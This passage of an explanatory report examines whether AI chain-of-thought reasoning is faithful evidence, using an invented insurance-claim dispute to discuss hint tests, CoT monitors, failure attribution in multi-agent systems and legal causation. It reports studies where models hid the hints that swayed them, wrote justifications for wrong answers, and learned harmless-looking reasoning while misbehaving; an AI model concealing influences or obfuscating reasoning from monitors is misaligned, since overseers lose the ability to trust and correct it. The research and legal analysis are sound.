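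- Soundness: the steps have to meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the applicable law. The step from three weeks to "not met" is sound. Counting the weeks since the first appointment as weeks of physiotherapy would not be.

Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about soundness. They write that it isn't a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly, but then say that all four conditions, including soundness, are necessary. The marking instructions for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a faithfulness benchmark, allow reasoning with factual errors to count as faithful. That rule is better for legal purposes because a claimant needs a faithful record of the model's bad reasoning.

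### Planting a hint

The most common test checks completeness by putting something in the model's input and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

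Barez and colleagues summarize an early version of this test, which Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering.

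Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. They planted six types of hint in questions from two standard tests, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. This training seems to help a good deal, but the difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures shows that the result also depends heavily on the hints.

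M was in effect an accidental hint. To estimate how often the reviewer would leave out a hint that mattered, an expert could plant similar items in the memory store and measure how often the agents mention the ones that change the outcome. Suppose they mention 25% of them. The reviewer's reasoning would then omit M 75% of the time if M had changed the outcome, and nearly always if it hadn't. The omission is therefore weak evidence that M didn't change the outcome.

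The expert should also report how often the planted items change the outcome. Counting mentions alone would not distinguish an agent that ignores the items from one that follows them without saying so. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* therefore recommends measuring both mentions and changes in outcome.

### Changing the reasoning

The expert tests relevance and dependence by editing the reasoning and letting the model finish from there. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the text off early or inserting errors. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer despite such edits. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which a model's reasoning about the square root of 144 included the step "144 = 12 × 12". When researchers deleted the step, the model still answered 12.

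*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that, in one company's family of models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model depended most on its written reasoning. Larger models may have less need to write down their steps.

In the insurance case, the expert would change the number of weeks in the reviewer's text from "three" to "eight." If the recommendation then switched to payment, the number affected the decision, and the theory that the agent refuses all expensive operations would look much weaker. But the test wouldn't show where "three" came from, so M could still be the source.

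If the recommendation stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret. The model may not have used its written reasoning, or it may have a second internal route to the same answer. It may also have corrected the edit, because M and the retriever's summary S are still in its input and both give three weeks. A changed recommendation isn't conclusive either. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning can be unlike anything the model would write itself, and that alone may change its behaviour.

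*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* proposes a version of this test for agents that consult outside sources. The test keeps the evidence fixed, edits the reasoning, and measures whether the evidence still supports the final answer. This suits a claims system because an insurer needs to know whether bad reasoning can lead an agent to an answer that a good document doesn't support.

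### Asking the question backwards

A lawyer could object that planted hints and edited text reveal only how a model behaves when someone interferes with it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this problem by asking ordinary factual questions in both directions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself. The researchers put 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 leading models and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that kind of question.

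Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from their hemispheres and answered "no". When asked instead whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and often answered "no" again. In other question pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date suited the answer.

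The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. The researchers can't rule out that a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model kept the same facts and changed only its argument, so differences in recall can't explain those cases.

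The claimant's expert could use the same method without planting anything, by asking the insurer's agents many times whether the claimant has met the physiotherapy condition and equally often whether the claimant has failed to meet it. If the agents tended to answer "no" to both questions, their written reasons could not fully explain their answers. The method works best when a question has one right answer, so it would reveal less about a decision on whether to waive the six-week rule.

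Correct answers can also come with poor reasoning. One competition maths problem required Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, to find every exponent for which an equation has whole-number solutions. The model tried one example for the exponent 2 and wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints. It correctly concluded that only the exponent 1 works, but the text contains no such examination.

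### How many researchers rely on it anyway

Barez and colleagues examined how often researchers treat a chain of thought as showing how a model works. They collected the 1,000 most recent arXiv papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned the technique in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful. This was true of 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The legal work they discuss includes prompts that lead a model through a syllogism before it predicts a judgment. The prompts' designers describe the result as more explainable.

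The legal figure comes from only 13 papers, and even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 54%. The overall figure is probably somewhat too high. When a person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two were within one level of each other 80% of the time. In ten cases, GPT-4o found a claim that depended on faithful reasoning and the person did not, mostly because the paper used chains of thought in its method without claiming that they explained anything. Still, even at half the reported rate, more than a hundred papers would make such a claim, and an expert who cites one in court should expect questions about it.

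### Whether hint tests ask too much

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any account in sentences must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. In one of their other tests on these supposedly unfaithful texts, they replaced the entire reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so the reasoning had some effect on the answer.

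They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. If n sampled answers follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 samples mention the hint, the score is 0.2 for one sample and 0.78 for five. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra samples barely raised the score. M is a stray data record, so it is arguably more like the metadata than the professor's opinion.

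Their most useful technique for a dispute is causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect it has directly. For M, the expert would obtain two pieces of reasoning from the policy reviewer, one written with M and the three-week figure in its input and one written without them. The expert would then swap them, as in this invented example:

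| Input | Reasoning supplied | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Without M | Written without M | 5% |
| With M | Written without M | 15% |
| Without M | Written with M | 90% |

The direct effect is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points, and the effect through the reasoning is 90 − 5 = 85 points. M would have influenced the decision almost entirely through reasoning that never mentions M. Zaman and Srivastava found such effects in all three small models with the professor hint, and in several of their tests on two larger models.

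A weak point of the study is the model they used to detect mentions of the hint, which had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated two of the tests on cases where none of the hint's words appeared, and the findings held.

A text can omit a hint and still contribute to the answer, so hint tests alone don't show that written reasoning has no effect on the decision. This doesn't help the insurer much. A claimant who asks why a claim was refused wants to know what decided it, and an explanation that leaves out another patient's file can fairly be called incomplete. A court also has the reasoning from only one run, and that text is no more complete because the agent might have mentioned M in one of fifteen further attempts.

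### When the task needs the reasoning

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made the strongest case for written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models maths problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue. Some clues were trivial, while others took several steps to decode, such as counting the letters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 runs in which a model couldn't decode the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both its decoding steps and its use of the clue.

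METR also built a detector, using OpenAI's o3, that read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues.

The result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the reasoning passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step. In one of METR's examples, the reasoning attributes the numbers in a clue to a dream but passes because it shows all the arithmetic. This definition is sensible for catching a model misbehaving, but the policy reviewer's text would also pass. That text shows the full comparison of three with six but attributes the three to the wrong source, and the dispute is about where the three came from.

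Comparing three with six is also so easy for a model that it doesn't need to write the comparison down. METR's finding would be more reassuring for a claim that required a long calculation, such as applying an annual limit across several treatments, but many insurance decisions depend on judgment instead. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues) studied analytical and commonsense problems and found that ordinary and reasoning models often produced the chain of thought after they had already reached an answer. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did rely on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that monitoring is safe just because a model needs its chain of thought to complete the task.

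### What changed in 2026

Most of these figures come from models that have since been replaced by stronger ones. The trend looked good for a while. Models trained to reason acknowledged more of the hints they used and contradicted themselves less, and OpenAI described their reasoning as generally easy to monitor. But the company's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted at length in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that its reasoning is harder to monitor. Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. In one length range, it controlled 60.9% of its chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

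OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, and it reports that monitors that also see the model's actions still work. It attributes the decline to greater intelligence, while the commentary argues that something else must have contributed. Whatever the cause, an expert can't assume that the result of a faithfulness test on last year's model holds for this year's model.

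Training can also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning learned to produce it while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. It concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably not substantial, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence for this largely but not entirely reassuring. A claimant's lawyer should ask the model's developer whether it graded the model's reasoning during training, deliberately or by accident.

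*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that a model's reasoning was less faithful to its answer when the model was less certain of that answer, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across the models and datasets tested. Faithfulness had no consistent link with whether the answer was correct, so an insurer can't defend its agents' reasoning by showing that they usually decide correctly. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) concludes that automatic measures of unfaithfulness fail where models are wrong, and wrong decisions are the ones people dispute.

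### Raising an alarm and proving a ground

Written reasoning can still be useful. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere jointly argued for monitoring it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls it "a new and fragile opportunity". A monitor can work without a complete account of the model's computation, as long as enough of the troubling part appears in the text.

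OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also by OpenAI researchers, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. METR's detector scores 0.993 × 0.962 = 0.955 out of 1 on this measure. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their test data and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so an outside expert can now use them.

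A monitor this good could still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose an insurer sends 10,000 refusal letters and 1% of them rely on another patient's file. A monitor with METR's rates would flag about 99 of those 100 letters and about 376 (3.8%) of the other 9,900. This would help a regulator, who could check 475 files instead of 10,000. But only about one in five flagged letters would have relied on the wrong file, so a flag alone can't persuade a court that a particular claimant's letter did. These rates also come from maths problems, and an insurer's monitor might do much worse.

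Failing a check is also more conclusive than passing one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) shows this formally for driving models that describe the road, justify a manoeuvre and then steer. If the reasoning really produces the steering, each stage must be consistent with the ones before it, so an inconsistency shows that the reasoning is not a faithful account. Consistency does not prove that the account is faithful, because the model may have selected the manoeuvre by some other process and generated a justification to match. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise conclude that written reasoning is better for discounting a bad output than for certifying a good one.

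In the insurance case, the reviewer's figure of three weeks doesn't match the eight weeks in the clinic's note N, which is enough to justify an investigation. If N had also shown three weeks, the text would have passed the check, but the decision could still have rested on a ground the text left out.

Written reasoning is hard to assess, even for a reader who has the correct answer. Li and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code, and gave them the code and the reference answers. One analysis claimed that certain characters in a text would make it overflow the memory set aside for it. All three judges accepted this claim. Two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same character. Across three analysed models, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.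 For one of these models, they chose the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time.

In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers a planted hint had changed. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success was not evidence about the reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore want anyone who relies on a chain of thought to state exactly what they claim, which text they examined, and whether each link in the argument is supported, unsupported or assumed. In the insurer's claim that it refused because of the clinic's records, the link from the written reasoning to the model's computation would be an assumption until someone tested it.

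### Reasoning inside a chain of agents

Most of these experiments use one model at a time. *Thoughts without Thinking* (Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues, 2025) studies written reasoning in a multi-agent system meant to guide factory technicians, using toy vehicle assembly as the test. Separate agents planned the work, retrieved the instructions, wrote the answers and checked them for safety. The researchers compared three small models with versions trained to reason in writing, and people and GPT-4o scored the results.

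The reasoning versions gave worse answers. The quality of the reasoning was only weakly related to that of the answer, and reviewers often rated the reasoning incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong. Manuvinakurike and colleagues call such texts "explanations without explainability". When a user asked what the toy's dump box connects to, the reasoning began with the toy's instructions, moved on to real vehicles, and ended with a clutch and a transmission that the toy doesn't have.

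Their experiment measured whether the reasoning was good and helpful, not whether it was faithful. In the dump box example, the text may well describe how the model went wrong, since the same clutch and transmission appear in the answer, but it doesn't show why the model departed from the instructions. The researchers suggest that the model may have preferred a more familiar subject, or that the retrieval agent may have had trouble fitting the instructions into the context. We can't tell which explanation is right from the answering agent's reasoning, because the second concerns something that happened before that agent started.

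The insurer's decision writer is in a similar position. Suppose it wrote, "The policy reviewer reports three weeks, and the policy requires six, so refuse." That reasoning could satisfy all four of Barez and colleagues' conditions as an account of the decision writer's own step, but it would not mention M, which the decision writer never saw.

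## Tracing a conclusion through several agents

The insurer's decision writer refused the claim after the policy reviewer reported three weeks of physiotherapy. An investigator tracing that figure has to work backwards through the policy reviewer's report and the retriever's summary to the documents those agents read, and the source of a fact can be lost at each handoff.

### How evidence gets lost between agents

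Summarizing is the simplest way to lose a source. The clinical reviewer reads only S, so it can't tell that the figure of three weeks comes from another patient's file. In *Dealog*, Chakraborty, Shekhar and colleagues (2026) describe DeALOG, a system whose five agents answer questions about tables, text and images and communicate only through a shared log. The researchers sorted its wrong answers by their main cause. The final answer dropped or misused correct evidence already in the log in 20% of the errors on questions that needed two or three steps, and in 34% of the errors on questions that needed eight or more.

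Shared memory causes a different problem. M became misleading only when the software supplied it for someone else's claim. Zhu and colleagues point out that existing interpretability tools don't show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), lists four kinds of failed handoff from earlier work: missing data, drifting references, corrupted content, and an agent that can't do its part. M looks like a drifting reference, since "three weeks" stayed the same but came to describe a different patient.

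Agents also copy one another. If the clinical reviewer and the policy reviewer both report three weeks, the decision writer or a judge could mistake this for confirmation from two sources, even though both reports derive from M. In one of DeALOG's successful runs, one agent posted a corrupted figure from a table, and the system recovered because another agent had found the correct figure in a separate text. Agreement between agents is good evidence only when they have read different sources, and the provenance graph can show whether they did.

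Errors often become visible long after they occur. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent misreads something at one step. The misreading narrows its reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and makes the task fail after seven. Each later step may look sensible given what came before it. An investigator who starts at the failure and looks for the nearest strange entry will probably blame the wrong step.

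Finally, a busy system handles many requests at once, so entries from different claims are mixed together in the log. Zhu and colleagues warn that this makes it very hard to tell which request failed and whether one run affected another. A claim number on every entry would let the insurer separate the runs. The software would also have to log each memory item's version for the insurer to see whether an agent working on one claim had changed the shared memory between two steps of another.

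### Naming the agent and the step

Researchers have tried to automate this search for the agent and step that caused a run to fail, which they call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled all of these systems automatically except Magentic-One, which people designed by hand.

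In the benchmark, a decisive error is a mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one. If a run has several, the earliest counts. Three experts labelled the runs, discussed every case any of them was unsure about, and then checked one another's work. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the whole process took 84 hours in total.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model to find the errors in three ways:

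- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

The following averages for GPT-4o give equal weight to the two kinds of system, and to runs in which the model had access to the correct answer to the task and runs in which it did not.

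| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can act many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. This makes the agent easier to identify than the exact step. The best method was only slightly more accurate than guessing at finding the exact step, and accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three methods on the longest logs (93 to 130 steps).

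The methods were more useful across many runs, where all of them correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that made decisive errors most often. A regulator could use them this way to see which part of an insurer's system deserves attention, even though individual results would be too unreliable to use against the insurer in a single case.

An investigator in a dispute may not know the correct answer, so *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests its method without it by default. In the knee injury claim, N settles the number of weeks. But if the parties disagreed about whether the surgery was necessary, using a tool that requires the correct answer would mean assuming what the court has to decide.

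### Fuller logs and trained tools

Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, nobody could reliably find the error from the outputs alone. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with each agent's full input, its configuration and a working copy of the system.

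With these full traces, their best method for reading a log identified the correct agent 65.9% of the time and the correct step 30.3% of the time. With outputs only, it scored about 54% and 17%. Allowing the method to rerun parts of the system to check suspected errors raised its step accuracy to 33.3%. Recording the inputs therefore helped much more than the reruns did, though the reruns mostly tested one step at a time. When the method wasn't given the correct answer, its step accuracy with reruns fell to 27.6%.

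Early errors were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One. The log-reading method located 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. This suggests that the problem in the insurance case would be hard to find, because it starts with the first agent.

Other researchers have built specialized tools, including AgenTracer, a small model trained to find decisive errors. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers made labelled examples by replaying failed runs with changes and by inserting errors into runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) puts the training set at about 2,500 failed runs. Another tool, CHIEF, turns the log into a causal graph with several levels, then works backwards through it to separate original errors from their later effects. A language model infers the graph's links from the log, so they need checking like any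 other inferred links.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, present a method that scored higher on Who&When than the others they compared. An open model reads the log, and ReCast records the model's internal activity at each step. It compares this activity with the average for successful runs, and a second, trained network ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the original error. ReCast examines the model that reads the log, so it reveals nothing about the internal workings of the agents themselves. These are the percentages of runs in which each method found the exact step, as Jin and colleagues report them:

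| Method | Who&When, automatic systems | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4 | 5.8 | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| Step-by-step with GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0 | 19.0 | 29.4 | 15.9 |
| AgenTracer | 37.3 | 20.7 | not tested | not tested |
| CHIEF | 39.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 25.2 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 27.0 |

Methods that Jin and colleagues didn't compare can do better. For example, Chen and colleagues had already reached 33.0% on TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs by rerunning the system with the correct answer available.

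On two other benchmarks, ReCast found the step 84.1% of the time (AFTraj-2K) and 91.4% of the time (Who&When Pro). For those tests it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark, whereas for the results in the table it was trained on a separate collection. Who&When Pro is also easier, since a random guess is right 26% of the time. Even so, an insurer that wants a reliable tool would probably have to train it on labelled failures from its own system.

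On these figures, an expert who relied on ReCast alone to name the step in a new system would be wrong more often than right, which is a poor error rate to present under Rule 702. ReCast is better at producing a shortlist, since its top five choices on the Captain-Agent runs included the correct step 78% of the time. The expert can then test those candidates. Qi and colleagues describe a method for this called DoVer, which treats any conclusion drawn from a log as a hypothesis and intervenes in the run to check it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) mentions another, REFLECT, which makes a specific repair for each suspected cause and replays the run.

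### When experts disagree about the cause

Tracing the conclusion is difficult partly because researchers define the decisive error differently, and in the insurance case three different agents could be at fault depending on the definition. Zhang and colleagues imagine correcting one step and assume that the later steps then go right. The earliest decisive error is then the retriever's use of M in S. Jin and colleagues define the decisive error by rerunning the system from the corrected step. Even after S is corrected, the policy reviewer still reads M and may still report three weeks, so the decisive error could be the policy reviewer's. Chen and colleagues consider whose job it was to catch the mistake. If the decision writer was supposed to check figures against the clinic's note, they would blame the decision writer.

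None of these definitions would identify M itself or the person who allowed agents to share memory between claims. Failure attribution was designed to help developers find which part of a system to repair, whereas a court wants to know which evidence and whose conduct led to the refusal.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failed run often has no single correct explanation. In one example, an agent starts by writing code. One analyst thinks it should have searched the web first, while another considers its approach reasonable. To measure such differences, Kim and colleagues hired three experienced AI engineers to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. The engineers worked independently, with no guidance on which strategy was right. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three engineers marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%,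 and only one marked 56.1%.

Their benchmark, MP-Bench, treats these disagreements as real ambiguity. It ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them, then scores a model on how closely its own ranking matches, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model overall, scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on automatic ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

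They have a good point about the benchmarks, and *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some Who&When Pro cases have several acceptable answers. But a mark from only one of three experts could be a careless error or a different point of view, and MP-Bench can't distinguish the two. A score of 0.44 also leaves a lot of room for improvement. For a court, the experts' disagreement matters more than the models' scores. If an expert testifies that one step was "the root cause", the other side should ask which definition the expert used and whether a colleague would have chosen the same step.

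### Running the claim again

The claimant's expert can avoid much of this argument by asking only whether the system still refuses when M is absent. This test is called counterfactual replay. Suppose the expert has the full record and access to the same models, and starts each run with the retriever. The expert runs the claim 20 times unchanged, then 20 times with each of three items removed in turn. The figures are invented.

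| Version | Refusals in 20 runs | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Without S | 17 | 85% | 62% to 97% |
| Without N | 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Without M | 4 | 20% | 6% to 44% |

Removing M lowers the refusal rate by 70 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 84 points. If M had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 60,000 such experiments.

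The letter cites N, but removing N makes no visible difference. Removing S makes no visible difference either, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The interval for S runs from a 27-point fall in refusals to a 17-point rise.

Removing S changes little because M, which contains the same wrong figure, also reaches the policy reviewer directly. This doesn't show that S is harmless. To test S, the expert has to keep M from the policy reviewer while supplying the original S. If the system then refuses in 16 of 20 runs, either route, direct or through S, is nearly enough on its own to produce a refusal. Removing M from the memory store has a large effect because it closes both routes. The policy reviewer can't read M, and the retriever writes a new summary without the figure of three weeks.

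Removing an item for a replay also changes other parts of the run. Without S, the clinical reviewer has nothing to read, so some of the 17 refusals may be due to an incomplete file. Without N, the agents have no proof of the claimant's treatment, which could itself be a reason to refuse. The expert should therefore read the letters and count how many still give three weeks as the reason. Removing M may cause the memory search to return the next closest match, perhaps a note about a third patient. Even deleting an irrelevant passage shortens the model's input and moves the rest of the text, which can alter the output.

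Replacing an item is often better than deleting it. The expert could swap M for a note of the same length about parking, or change only "three" to "eight" in M. If both changes cut refusals about as much as deletion did, the three-week figure is the likely reason. The expert should choose the versions and the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps trying variations will eventually find one that favours their client.

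### What happened when researchers removed cited entries

Chakraborty and colleagues ran a test of this kind on DeALOG. They first measured groundedness, the share of an answer's content that a reader can trace to an entry in the shared log. It was 0.72 on one set of questions. This measure relies on matching words, so faithful paraphrases count as ungrounded. A version based on meaning gave 0.78.

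They then tested whether the system had used the entries it cited. They took 100 correct answers from each of three sets of questions, deleted the one entry each answer cited, and had the summarizing agent answer again. Where an answer cited no particular entry, they deleted the one that overlapped most with the answer. The answer changed in 64%, 70% and 60% of cases.

So the citations were usually real. The insurer's letter would do badly on the same test, because removing N left the refusal rate at 90%.

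The other 106 answers stayed the same. In 81% of those cases, a second entry in the log stated the same fact, so the problem with S and M seems to be common. If the researchers had stopped at the first result, they might have concluded that the cited entry was irrelevant in more than a third of cases, when in most of those the system had another copy of the fact. A careful expert would look for duplicates before the replay and remove them together.

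The test reran only the summarizing agent and left the rest of the log unchanged. It shows that the answer depended on an entry, but not whether the entry was true or where it came from. In one of DeALOG's failures, an agent gave a chart the wrong caption and no other evidence contradicted it, so the system recorded a wrong answer with a complete trail of sources.

A shared log might still have helped the insurer, because every agent in DeALOG can read all the evidence. In the insurance case, the decision writer would have seen N, but it and every other agent would also have seen M. With 30% of the evidence corrupted, DeALOG's accuracy fell by 6.4%, compared with 18% to 31% for three other systems with shared memory. DeALOG lost considerably more accuracy when its agents could not see the full log.

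### Dividing the effect between several causes

If S and the direct route from M are each nearly enough on their own to produce the conclusion, removing one at a time gives both too little credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a common way to deal with this. It averages the difference each contributor makes when it joins, over every possible order of joining.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this method fails when the contributors are parts of an agent system. The parts depend on one another too closely for anyone to measure them separately. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations, and the calculation needs a meaningful result for each. The insurer's four agents give 16 combinations, most of which can't complete the task. Without the decision writer, for instance, there is no letter. If the expert scores every incomplete system as zero, each agent receives a quarter of the credit,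 whatever it did wrong.

This objection is convincing for agents, although Qi and colleagues describe one method that uses Shapley values to locate responsible agents anyway. It has less force when the contributors are pieces of evidence, which an expert can usually remove without breaking the system. The replay gives approximate refusal rates for all four combinations of the two routes:

- neither route open: 20%
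- only S open: 80%
- only the direct route open: 85%
- both open: 90%

S raises the rate by 60 points (from 20% to 80%) if it comes first and by 5 points (from 85% to 90%) if it comes second. The direct route adds 65 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second.

Shapley value of S = (60 + 5) / 2 = 32.5 points

Shapley value of the direct route = (65 + 10) / 2 = 37.5 points

The two values add up to the full 70 points, and neither route looks harmless any more. But the evidence isn't fully independent, since S gives three weeks only because the retriever read M. The expert created the "only S open" combination artificially by supplying a saved copy. These shares also don't determine how much a court should order each party to pay, which normally depends on fault as well as causation.

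### The legal tests for causation

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose the claimant sues the insurer for letting its agents use other patients' files. Without that conduct, M would not have reached any agent, so the relevant comparison is between the 90% refusal rate with M and the 20% rate without it. In 100 runs with M, about 90 would end in refusal. At most about 20 of those refusals would have happened anyway, so at least about 70 of the 90, or 78%, would not have happened without M.

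Civil courts generally ask whether causation is more likely than not, and 78% is well above half. But with only 20 runs per version, the 95% interval for this figure is roughly 46% to 91%. If the rates stayed the same over 100 runs per version, the interval would narrow to about 67% to 85%. Extra runs are cheap compared with a lawsuit, so the claimant's expert has little reason to stop at 20.

The but-for test fails when each of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. The classic example is two fires that merge and burn down a house. The house would have burned without either one of the fires, so under a strict but-for test neither person who started a fire is liable. Courts have rejected this result. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a railway liable for a fire that had merged with another, even though either would have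 destroyed the property.

The insurer could face this problem if it bought its agents from different suppliers. The company that made the retriever could point out that the system refused 17 times in 20 without the retriever's summary. The company that made the policy reviewer could point out that the system refused 16 times in 20 when the reviewer never saw M. Both statements are true, and if the court accepted both as defences, the insurer could recover from neither supplier.

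Legal scholars have proposed a better test for such cases, which Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It treats something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Lawyers call it the NESS test. In the insurance case, there are two such sets:

- clause P, M as the policy reviewer read it directly, and agents that apply the six-week rule;
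- clause P, S with its figure of three weeks, and agents that apply the six-week rule.

The first set no longer leads to a refusal without M, and the second no longer does without S. Both M and S can therefore count as causes, even though removing S from the complete system changed almost nothing. P belongs to both sets, but N belongs to neither because a note showing eight weeks does not contribute to a refusal for having completed only three.

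The test was not designed for systems whose answers vary between runs. Neither set produced a refusal in every run, so a court would have to accept that a refusal rate of 80% or 85% is close enough to "sufficient". Criminal courts may also insist on the but-for test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court applied it to a law that increases a drug dealer's sentence when a death "results from" the drug, at least where the drug alone would not have been enough to kill the victim.

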